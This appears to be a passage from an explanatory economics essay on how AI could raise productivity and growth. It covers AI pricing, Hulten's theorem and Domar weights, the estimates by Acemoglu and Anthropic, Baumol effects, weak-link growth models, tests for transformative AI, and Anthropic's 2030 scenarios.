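The translator's wage no longer affects the price once a second AI company offers the same quality. If that company charges $6, the first can charge little more than $6. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says one company is unlikely to take the whole market. Brunicki also expects pressure on Anthropic from industry-specific models that companies build on cheaper open-source systems.

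Sellers have more pricing power when their product is hard to copy or replace. The NYU Stern slides describe a mass market for basic AI tools, where the company with the lowest costs has the advantage, and a premium market that includes replacements for highly paid labor. Closed models, which customers cannot modify or build on, allow higher margins but cost more to develop and maintain. Products built around a client's own data are harder to displace, and trust matters because clients give the AI access to their secrets.

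Scarce computing also keeps prices up, but the gain may go to whoever owns the computers or designs the chips. The cost of computing that limits an AI lab's price can therefore include a large profit for another company, such as Nvidia.

Anthropic's accounts contain evidence on both sides. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, reports that compute costs fell from more than 250 percent of quarterly revenue to 48 percent. Since those costs include training, customers were paying well over the cost of the computing used to answer their requests. But he reports that revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models.

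Large customers may be able to negotiate lower prices. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for 25 percent of revenue in the figures Damodaran used, and for 21 percent in the third quarter according to the research firm Sacra. The number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year on Claude rose from under 100 to 1,900 in a year, which makes Anthropic less dependent on any one customer.

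Anthropic argues that businesses will not abandon Claude once it is integral to their operations. Damodaran considers this claim not yet fully tested. Switching costs would have to be substantial to protect a high price. An agency that buys 1,000 translations a year at $30 each could save $24,000 a year by switching to an equally good model at $6 each. Even if moving its files and retraining its staff cost $24,000, it would recover the money within a year.

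## What a sector's share of GDP says about its effect on growth

Better AI can raise the output of the whole economy, regardless of how AI sellers and their customers divide the gains. Economists often estimate this effect from the size of the industry that improves, using a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. This method works well for small improvements but can be far off for large ones.

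### Hulten's theorem

The theorem concerns total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give a formula that amounts to this for a single industry:

Growth in the economy's TFP = growth in the industry's TFP × (the industry's sales ÷ GDP)

Economists call the ratio of a sector's sales to GDP its Domar weight. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) uses oil as an example. Oil sales normally equal about 2 percent of GDP, so if oil producers get 1 percent less output from the same inputs, the economy loses about 0.02 percent of its output.

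Sales divided by GDP is the right ratio for estimating how much an industry's productivity growth adds to GDP, though not for measuring the industry's share of the economy. A more productive company gets more out of all its inputs, including those it buys. The design company, for example, sells a $100 program and spends $25 on an AI code generator. If it becomes 1 percent more productive, it produces $101 worth of programs with the same staff and the same code generator. The economy gains $1, which is 1 percent of the company's sales, while 1 percent of its $75 of value added would be only 75 cents.

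Domar weights add up to more than one because sales count the same output at several stages. In the earlier chain of an application company, an AI lab, a cloud provider, a power company and a chip maker, total sales were $215 and GDP was $120, so the weights sum to 1.79. If all five companies became 1 percent more productive, GDP would rise by 1.79 percent, because each company would benefit from cheaper inputs and add its own improvement before selling to the next.

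The theorem assumes perfect competition, in which prices equal costs and moving resources from one use to another brings no gain. The AI industry fits this assumption poorly. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia spends $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000. When prices are that far above costs, sales don't reliably show what additional output is worth.

New suppliers are another problem, because a company that did not exist last year had a Domar weight of zero. Baqaee and three coauthors found that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs fell by about 0.3 percent for every 1 percent of suppliers they added, whereas under the theorem's assumptions costs would not have changed. Supplier turnover could account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. If AI labs are similar, their customers benefit in a way that the labs' sales do not measure.

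### AI sales at 0.5 percent of GDP

Suppose AI companies have sales of $165 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of US GDP. If they become 10 percent more productive, the economy's TFP rises by 0.05 percent:

10% × 0.005 = 0.05%

That is about $16.5 billion of extra output a year. It already includes whatever customers save through lower AI prices, so adding those savings would count them twice.

Customers can also learn to make better use of the AI they already buy. Suppose the industries that use AI have sales equal to 40 percent of GDP, and reorganizing their work makes them 1 percent more productive. TFP then rises by 0.4 percent, eight times as much as in the first case. This calculation weights the productivity gain by the customers' sales and does not use the AI companies' 0.5 percent. AI's share of GDP therefore does not limit its effect on growth.

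### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent

The best-known application of the theorem to AI uses tasks instead of industries. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percent a year. The estimate multiplies three inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those profitable to automate × cost saved

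The exposed tasks make up 19.9 percent of the economy's work. Acemoglu assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of them within the decade, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work. For the cost saved, he averages two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, in which AI saved 40 and 14 percent of labor costs. The average is 27 percent. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4 percent:

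0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

At the current size of the US economy, a gain of 0.66 percent is worth about $218 billion a year, twice the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. Acemoglu also calculates a lower figure of 0.53 percent, arguing that the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The next table changes the inputs to show how much each one matters.

| Assumption | TFP gain over ten years |
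|---|---|
| As published | 0.66% |
| Twice as many tasks exposed | 1.3% |
| AI saves 80% of labor costs instead of 27% | 2.0% |
| All exposed tasks profitable to automate | 2.9% |
| All three changes together | 17% |

The 23 percent figure is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, where the cost of building a system for one company often exceeded the savings. A business can now subscribe to a language model instead of building a system, and the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen steeply. The two experiments are also out of date, because they tested models from the first years of generative AI. Both problems make the estimate too low for current models, although it may still describe the technology Acemoglu had evidence on.

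### Recalculations with other inputs

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a reply by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated TFP growth of 0.7 percentage points a year. Over ten years that is about 7 percent, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. At least two of his inputs would have to be higher to produce that difference. Raising just one input to 100 percent would increase his result only fivefold for the exposed share, a little over fourfold for the profitable share, and less than fourfold for the saving in labor costs.

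Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* gets an even larger figure. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, which was about 1.4 hours on average, and how long it took with AI. The time saved averaged 80 percent. Anthropic then weighted each task by its share of US pay, assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations, and assumed that everyone would use AI for the others within ten years. The result is an additional 1.8 percent a year in labor productivity and 1.1 percent in TFP. (Labor productivity rises more because companies respond to higher TFP by investing in more equipment.)

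The share of work affected in the table below is Anthropic's total gain divided by the average gain per task, not a published figure.

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | about 11% |
| Labor cost or time saved on that work | 27% | 80% |
| Gain per task used in the formula | 0.27 | 1.61 |
| Labor's share | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | about 11% |

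Anthropic's result is about 16 times Acemoglu's. The larger share of work accounts for a factor of 2.4, the larger saving for a factor of 3, and the formula for another factor of 2. A worker who finishes a task in a fifth of the time is five times as productive at it. Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of five, which is 1.61, where Acemoglu would use the 80 percent saved, or 0.8. The logarithm is correct if employers keep spending the same amount on the task and so get five times as much of it done. If they have only as much of it done as before, the gain in labor productivity is closer to 0.9 percent a year than 1.8.

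The 80 percent is probably too high as well, because Claude cannot see the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have usually found smaller savings, including 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and that in some cases AI slowed people down. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a saving of 40 percent would add 0.34 percent a year to TFP, and 14 percent would add 0.10 percent, only slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* reports that Anthropic later reduced its estimate of labor productivity growth to about 1.0 percentage point a year, after allowing for tasks that Claude does not complete reliably.

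Claude's time estimates are somewhat informative. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. The calculation's result could also be too low, because it assumes that models stop improving for ten years and that AI does not speed up research.

### When the improvement is large

A fivefold gain in productivity is not a small change, and Hulten's theorem is only exact for small ones. The reason is that an industry's share of spending can change as it becomes more or less productive. Baqaee and Farhi show that a better approximation uses the average of the Domar weights before and after:

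Change in output ≈ ½ × (weight before + weight after) × change in the industry's productivity

(Both changes are in logarithms.) They apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, an average of 4.7 percent, and oil production fell about 13 percent below its trend. With the 1972 weight, the loss was 0.23 percent of world output:

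1.8% × −13% = −0.23%

With the average weight it was 0.61 percent, almost three times as much. Economists can make this correction only after they know how much the share of spending changed. To predict the effect of a future change, they need to know how easily buyers can replace the product with something else.

The same formula applies to gains. Suppose the price of an AI answer falls by a factor of 16 because AI companies have become more productive. The logarithm of 16 is 2.77, so if AI's weight stays at 0.5 percent, TFP rises by about 1.4 percent. If people respond to the lower price by spending three times as much on AI, the average of its weights before and after is 1 percent and the gain is 2.8 percent. If they need few additional answers and their spending falls almost to zero, the gain is 0.7 percent.

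Whether AI's share is rising or falling is therefore more informative than its size. So far spending on AI has risen as prices have fallen, which suggests that the theorem understates the gain when it uses last year's weight. The evidence isn't conclusive, because spending would also have risen if companies were only experimenting with a new product.

### Electricity and Walmart

Baqaee and Farhi compare electricity production with Walmart. Both have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP (EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* puts the figure at 3 percent), so under Hulten's theorem they are equally important. But if Walmart closed, its customers would shop elsewhere, whereas most factories, offices and shops would have to close if power stations did.

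In *Zero Energy Day*, Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026) use transaction data to estimate that a nationwide blackout in Chile reduced economic activity by 35 percent that day. A Domar weight of 4 percent for electricity would suggest a loss of about 4 percent. People made up half of the lost activity over the following days, leaving a loss of around 17 percent of a day's output. Chile's spending on electricity may differ from America's, but not by enough to explain this gap. A month-long blackout would presumably cause a larger loss per day, because backup generators would run out of fuel and people could not keep postponing their purchases.

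Electricity accounts for a small share of spending because its price is low. Buyers pay the same price for the power that runs an operating room as for the power that lights an empty corridor, and that price reflects the cost of generating it, not the value of its most important uses. Losing electricity would be a catastrophe, even though doubling the supply would add little in a country where everyone already has enough.

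Losing AI today would be more like losing Walmart than losing electricity, because most organizations that use AI could go back to their old methods. That would change if companies stopped employing people who knew how to do the work without it. Losing AI could then cost the economy many times more, even if AI's share of GDP stayed the same.

### The Baumol effect

Industries that improve quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1950, while a factory worker produces far more. Barbershops have to compete with factories for staff, so wages rise in both jobs and haircuts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people don't replace haircuts with more manufactured goods, a growing share of their spending goes to the work that has improved least. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the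 1960s.

Industries that improve slowly gain weight in the total, which slows growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US total factor productivity grew by 68 percent between 1948 and 2014. If every industry had kept its 1948 weight, the same improvements within industries would have produced growth of 87 percent.

An economy with two kinds of work shows how this could apply to AI. People spend 20 percent of their income on paperwork and 80 percent on care, and one is a poor substitute for the other. AI then increases the amount of paperwork the economy can do, while the amount of care stays the same. In the formula, both quantities start at 1:

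Output = 100 ÷ (0.2 ÷ paperwork + 0.8 ÷ care)

| Amount of paperwork | Output | Paperwork's share of spending | Output if the share stayed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 11% | 115 |
| 10 | 122 | 2.4% | 158 |
| 100 | 124.7 | 0.2% | 251 |
| Unlimited | 125 | 0% | Unlimited |

The last column is a good approximation of the actual result when paperwork doubles, but it is wrong by a factor of two when paperwork increases a hundredfold. Output can never exceed 125, because nobody can use more paperwork without more care. When AI has raised output nearly as much as it can, paperwork accounts for almost none of the economy. A small share of GDP might therefore mean either that AI has added little output or that it has already added nearly all it can.

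Output is limited to 125 only if the people who used to do the paperwork stay idle. If they moved into care and were as good at it as the workers already there, the amount of care would rise by a quarter and output would reach 156. So the gain from automation depends as much on where the displaced workers go as on how good the AI is.

### Models of growth with human bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this reasoning in a 2019 model of AI and growth. In their model, production requires many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and machines take over more of them each year. Growth depends on the remaining tasks, which they describe as "what is essential and yet hard to improve" in a passage Anthropic quotes. Growth can still become explosive if machines eventually do every task, including the research that produces new ideas.

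Jones and Tonetti extend this model and fit it to American data. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". One of their formulas gives the increase in output if AI became infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a share s of GDP:

New output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and when it is 1, each task's share of spending never changes. The paper mostly uses 0.3.

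| Elasticity of substitution | Infinite software (2% of GDP) | Infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.7% | +14% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% |

The assumption about substitution matters more than any measurement of AI's abilities. For cognitive work, the gain is 17 times as large in the last row as in the first. The formula, like the limit of 125 in the paperwork example, holds everything else constant, so it leaves out what displaced workers could produce in other jobs. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks, although infinite software would surely lead to products that nobody makes today.

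Computers are the main historical evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones saying that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the US economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Computers and semiconductors fell in price so fast that their share of spending stayed small, and people still had to decide what to compute.

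Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the first, machines continue to improve at the pace of the past 70 years, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where they outpaced workers by 9.5 points a year. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

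In the slower simulation, capital's share of income stays at around 36 percent even as machines gradually take over nearly every task. Each newly automated task raises the share, while falling costs for previously automated tasks reduce it, so someone watching only the shares would see no sign of the change.

The paper behind these simulations is preliminary, and its data are rough. The researchers measured how many tasks each industry had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), praises Jones for taking powerful AI seriously but expects automation to happen earlier, with growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Both agree that automating almost everything would transform growth. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that acceleration requires automating "the vast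 majority of the weak links". They disagree about how long that will take and how much the remaining human tasks will hold back the rest of the economy.

### Fogel and the railroads

Economic historians faced a similar problem with railroads, which many had considered indispensable to American growth. In a 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Robert Fogel asked how much more it would have cost to move the same freight in 1890 by canal, river and wagon. He called the difference the social saving:

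Social saving = amount of freight × (cost without railroads − cost by railroad)

If railroads carried 50 billion ton-miles of freight at 1 cent each, and the alternatives would have cost 2 cents, the social saving would be $500 million. The railroads' revenue from that freight would coincidentally also be $500 million. If the alternatives would have cost 5 cents, the social saving would be $2 billion, but the revenue would be the same.

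Fogel estimated the social saving at less than 5 percent of national output in 1890. By this measure, the country would have reached its 1890 level of income perhaps two years later without railroads. The figure covers freight but not passengers, and Fogel considered it an upper limit, because shippers would have sent fewer goods if transport had cost more.

The main criticism is that the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. Without railroads, many of the farms, factories and cities of 1890 would have been elsewhere or not existed. Companies could not have sold to a national market or built plants large enough to supply it. Canals carrying all the traffic might also have become congested. More recently, the economists Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg found much larger gains, because railroads moved labor and capital to places where they were worth more than they cost. Hulten's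 theorem excludes such gains by assuming that markets are already efficient.

Fogel's method is easy to apply to AI. In Anthropic's sample, the average conversation covers work that would have cost about $55 in pay. If Claude saves 80 percent of the time, the social saving is $44 per conversation, before subtracting the cost of the AI. As with railroads, this estimate is too high for work that nobody would have paid $55 for. It also leaves out businesses that exist only because AI is cheap, where Fogel's critics would expect most of the benefit.

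### AI and productivity in 2026

Most estimates so far are forecasts or thought experiments, and AI's effect on American productivity is still hard to find in the official statistics. Carollo and colleagues note that US productivity growth has risen in recent years but attribute most of the increase to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless expect large and lasting effects eventually, because AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies in its wide use, its continuing improvement and the inventions that build on it.

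Investment can raise GDP growth without any gain in TFP. According to Arora, growth in the information industry's capital was one of the top contributors to US GDP growth between 2021 and 2024. The industry acquired more servers and software, which could have raised GDP growth even if no one produced more with each server.

Highfill and Samuels looked for an effect on TFP by comparing industries. They used Census Bureau surveys to identify the quarter of sectors where the most companies used AI in 2022, and tested whether productivity then grew faster in those sectors than in the others. It grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster.

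| TFP growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 |
| Other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 2.15 |

About 40 percent of the estimated effect comes from worsening productivity in industries that used little AI. The method assumes that, without AI, these industries and the AI-intensive ones would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when industries were recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. Output in the AI-intensive industries grew 2.3 percentage points a year faster than in the others during those two years, down from 3.0 points before, so AI did not visibly speed up their growth. The estimated gain in total factor productivity came from a fall in their use of labor and purchased services relative to the other industries.

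The effect is implausibly large for the amount of AI in use. In 2022, 5.2 percent of companies reported using AI, including those that had only tested it. If companies that used AI produced a tenth of the output in the AI-intensive industries, their annual TFP growth would have had to rise by about 21 percentage points to raise the whole group's by 2.1 points.

In an alternative model, Highfill and Samuels select the AI-intensive sectors by their use of AI in 2018 instead of 2022. The estimated effect on TFP falls to 0.9 points and is no longer statistically significant. The top of the 2018 list differs from that of the 2022 list only in having finance and insurance instead of education. Information, real estate, professional services and company management are on both. Because changing one sector cuts the estimate by more than half, the estimate is weak evidence about AI. The finding that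 AI-intensive industries reduced their use of labor relative to others is somewhat firmer, since it appears in both versions.

The data end in 2023, before most of the growth in AI use, and a clear answer may take years. Highfill and Samuels recall that in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked on the missing productivity gains from computers, and that economists needed about 13 years to agree on how much information technology had contributed. Those economists concluded that producing the technology had been the largest source of TFP growth since the mid-1990s, with little evidence of wider benefits to the industries using it. The new estimates cannot yet separate the gains from producing AI from the gains from using it, because the information sector contains many of AI's producers and some of its heaviest users.

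## Measures of economic transformation

Official statistics don't yet show a large effect of AI on productivity, and people who expect one disagree about how large it must be to count as transformative. Some compare AI with the industrial revolution without setting a number. Others set a threshold for economic growth, or look at AI's share of GDP or labor's share of income.

### A change on the scale of the industrial revolution

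The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A more detailed version requires at least one of the following:

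- AI can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI can do, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- A technology based on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

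Only the wage test includes a number, and it measures what AI can do rather than what employers use it for. Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. AI could therefore pass the wage test in a year of ordinary GDP growth.

Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the rough definition of the term imagine too small a change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

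### Growth of 10 or 30 percent a year

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, compares this with growth of about 3 percent a year since 1900. At 3 percent the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 percent it doubles in less than three.

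Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a lower threshold. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the real benchmark for AI was the world economy growing at 10 percent. He also mentioned a much easier test, 5 percent growth after inflation for developed countries.

Some people in the AI industry expect growth to pass these thresholds. OODAloop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction of 10 to 15 percent growth a year and writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of 30 percent or more.

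The industrial revolution would not have met either growth threshold. Income per person in the West grew by only about 0.75 percent a year when it began to rise, according to the economist Steven Landsburg, quoted in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*. The change was enormous because growth continued for generations. Unlike the growth thresholds, which concern the speed of change, Karnofsky's comparison concerns its eventual size.

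The same essay describes a test by the economist Benjamin Jones, who counts AI as transformative if it raises productivity tenfold. A tenfold increase takes 116 years at 2 percent annual growth, 24 years at 10 percent and 9 years at 30 percent. Ordinary growth would eventually produce the same increase, so the test needs a time limit.

A growth threshold also needs to apply to a large area over several years, so that a jump like Ireland's in 2015 doesn't count. Japan's economy doubled within a decade after the Second World War, but the country was largely adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

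### AI's share of GDP and labor's share of income

There is no agreed threshold for the share of GDP at which AI counts as economically transformative. The numerator should be AI's value added, which a satellite account would measure. Until one exists, the closest figure for the United States is Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, which was about 0.8 percent of GDP in 2025.

Labor's share of income is the part of national income that workers receive. A simple version, calculated from BEA data, divides compensation of employees by gross domestic income and comes to a little over half. Economists often add part of the income of the self-employed, which brings the share closer to 60 percent. If AI replaced workers on a large scale, the share would probably fall. However, there is no agreed threshold for economic transformation, and the share can fall for other reasons, such as higher profits in industries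 with little competition.

The table converts the tests into dollars, using US GDP of $32.4 trillion, world GDP of $120 trillion and global pay of $60 trillion.

| Test | Where it would show | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's wage test | No official series; estimates of AI's abilities combined with pay by occupation | Work that earns more than $30 trillion a year |
| World growth of 30% instead of 3% | Real GDP of all countries combined | $32.4 trillion of extra output in the first year |
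| World growth of 10% instead of 3% | Real GDP of all countries combined | $8.4 trillion of extra output in the first year |
| AI's share of GDP rises by 1 point | AI satellite account | $324 billion of value added a year |
| Labor's share falls by 1 point | Compensation of employees and gross domestic income | $324 billion of income a year |

At Davidson's threshold, world output would grow in one year by an amount equal to the American economy. The amount in Karnofsky's wage test happens to match the $30 trillion market that Anthropic was preparing to describe to investors. If that figure represents wages for work AI could do, Anthropic was claiming roughly what the test requires, although the test also requires AI to work unaided.

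### An extra $2.6 trillion

For the United States alone, raising growth from 2 to 10 percent for one year requires:

$32.4 trillion × (10% − 2%) = $2.6 trillion

The generative AI industry's worldwide revenue is approaching $200 billion a year, about a thirteenth of the $2.6 trillion increase in output. The increase in AI revenue is a better comparison, since both are increases. If the industry's revenue doubled next year, and all of the additional $200 billion were American value added that replaced no other output, it would raise US GDP growth by 0.6 percentage points.

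Each further year of 10 percent growth would require a larger increase in output than the year before. After ten years, GDP would be $84 trillion in constant prices, compared with $39 trillion at 2 percent growth.

However, AI companies' revenue need not account for most of the extra output, as in the example of the company that uses a $25 code generator to sell a second $100 program. If AI's customers produced the whole $2.6 trillion, AI companies' revenue from it would depend on the prices they charge.

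| AI companies' charge, as a share of the extra output | AI revenue |
|---|---|
| 1% | $26 billion |
| 10% | $260 billion |
| 50% | $1.3 trillion |

The rest would go to the customers' employees, owners and other suppliers. AI built in house would generate no AI revenue.

AI revenue could also rise by $2.6 trillion without any such growth, if it only replaced wages and the displaced workers stayed idle.

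### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Other statistics might change before GDP growth reaches a threshold. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for such changes. He defined an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI build on one another and growth rises rapidly.

He assumes that machines can easily replace workers. As the machines become cheaper, companies buy more of them, and a growing share of income goes to the machines' owners. Growth then depends less and less on the number of workers. Wages should still rise faster at first because each worker has more equipment, even though workers receive a smaller share of income.

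The table combines the results listed in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, with a recent update by Stanford researchers.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's update, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | Slowing | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising about half a point a year, so about a century away | Still rising along its earlier trend |
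| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices falling slowly, except for computers | Not included |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | Slowly falling | Dropped |
| Computers and software dominate the capital stock | Rising, but more than a century away | Rising; information equipment's share of all equipment is back to early 2000s levels |
| Wage growth accelerates | Slowing | Not included |

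Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". Commenters on the forum post objected that he used a fairly short period of data and a restrictive model of technological change. His century-long estimates also assume that the trends continue at a steady pace, whereas a singularity would break those trends. They show how far away a singularity would be if the trends held, but can't rule out a break.

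The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update, *Tracking the economic singularity*, dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall. The ratio might rise at first, as companies accumulate machines before the machines raise output much, then fall if each machine later produces far more. The update also left out two tests that are hard to measure: how easily capital can replace labor, and how much productivity growth official statistics miss.

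They added real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer and see less reason to save. They also added energy use and the share of a product's price that ultimately goes to capital. Suppose a $100 server contains $30 of chips, and the server maker pays $20 to its staff and $50 to its owners. If $20 of the chips' price goes to the chip maker's owners and $10 to its staff, capital's share of the server's price is 70 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make more machines without any human labor.

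Of the 12 indicators in the July 2026 update, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation, and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong results, for capital's share of income and for software and R&D as a share of business assets, are weaker evidence than their rating suggests. The method compares recent values with a trend held flat from 2010, so a series can be rated strong just by continuing a rise that began before generative AI. Growth in output and productivity, the most direct evidence, was neutral.

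### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Forecasters often report only some of these measures. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) has a table with columns for growth, labor's share, employment, computing and consumer surplus. The table's entry for a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast gives 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, but nothing for labor's share or consumer surplus.

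Anthropic's model of September 2026 covers growth, wages, labor's share and unemployment together. Korinek and colleagues divide work into tasks and assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. AI either helps a worker do a task or does it alone. Displaced workers then look for other jobs, which takes time. The initial gain in total factor productivity is approximately:

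TFP gain = labor's share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those done with AI × productivity gain per task

In the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The gain per task, 0.45, is a logarithm and equals a 57 percent increase. GDP rises by more than TFP because companies respond by adding capital.

| 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
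|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects, weighted by pay | 0% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Tasks done with AI, weighted by pay | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | n/a | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth, per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage above the path without AI | 0% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
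| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario exceeds 10 percent growth, and none reaches 30 percent. The substantial scenario would meet Nadella's lower threshold of 5 percent growth after inflation. In the extreme scenario, AI affects tasks that account for half of American pay, which is close to Karnofsky's wage test for one country. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

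The model cannot test Davidson's threshold, because it leaves out robots and much of the feedback between AI and research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that more than one reviewer thought this underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

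Epoch AI built another model, GATE, to connect low estimates like Acemoglu's with predictions of growth above 30 percent. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth accelerated more easily in GATE than they had expected, and that the model supported much larger investments in AI.

### Who would buy the extra output?

Anthropic's model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, objects that people who lose their jobs usually spend less, which reduces sales and causes more job losses. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot produce this feedback.

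The omission matters most in the extreme scenario. Workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, because higher wages outside cognitive occupations make up for the losses within them. Workers as a group could therefore buy about as much as they could without AI, while all of the additional income goes to owners of capital. Anthropic puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, about $10.9 trillion more than without AI. Companies can sell the extra output only if total spending rises by the same amount.

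Investment could supply the missing demand. The capital stock in the extreme scenario is 56 percent larger than without AI, and capital in the model is normally worth about 3.5 times annual GDP. The additional capital in 2030 would then be worth:

56% × 3.5 × $33.5 trillion = $66 trillion

That is almost two years of GDP, and companies would have to add it in less than four years. They now invest about $840 billion a year in American data centers and their equipment. On these numbers, raising enough savings might be harder than finding buyers. Korinek and colleagues allow for some of the money to come from abroad but do not model how much people save. If capital responds less to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 21 percent instead of 32, and the average wage falls 9 percent below its path without AI.

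The objection still matters because companies will not build factories and data centers on this scale if they expect their customers to lose their incomes. Government transfers or lower interest rates could support spending, but the model also leaves out policy responses. The 32 percent is best read as what the economy could produce if there were enough investment and demand.

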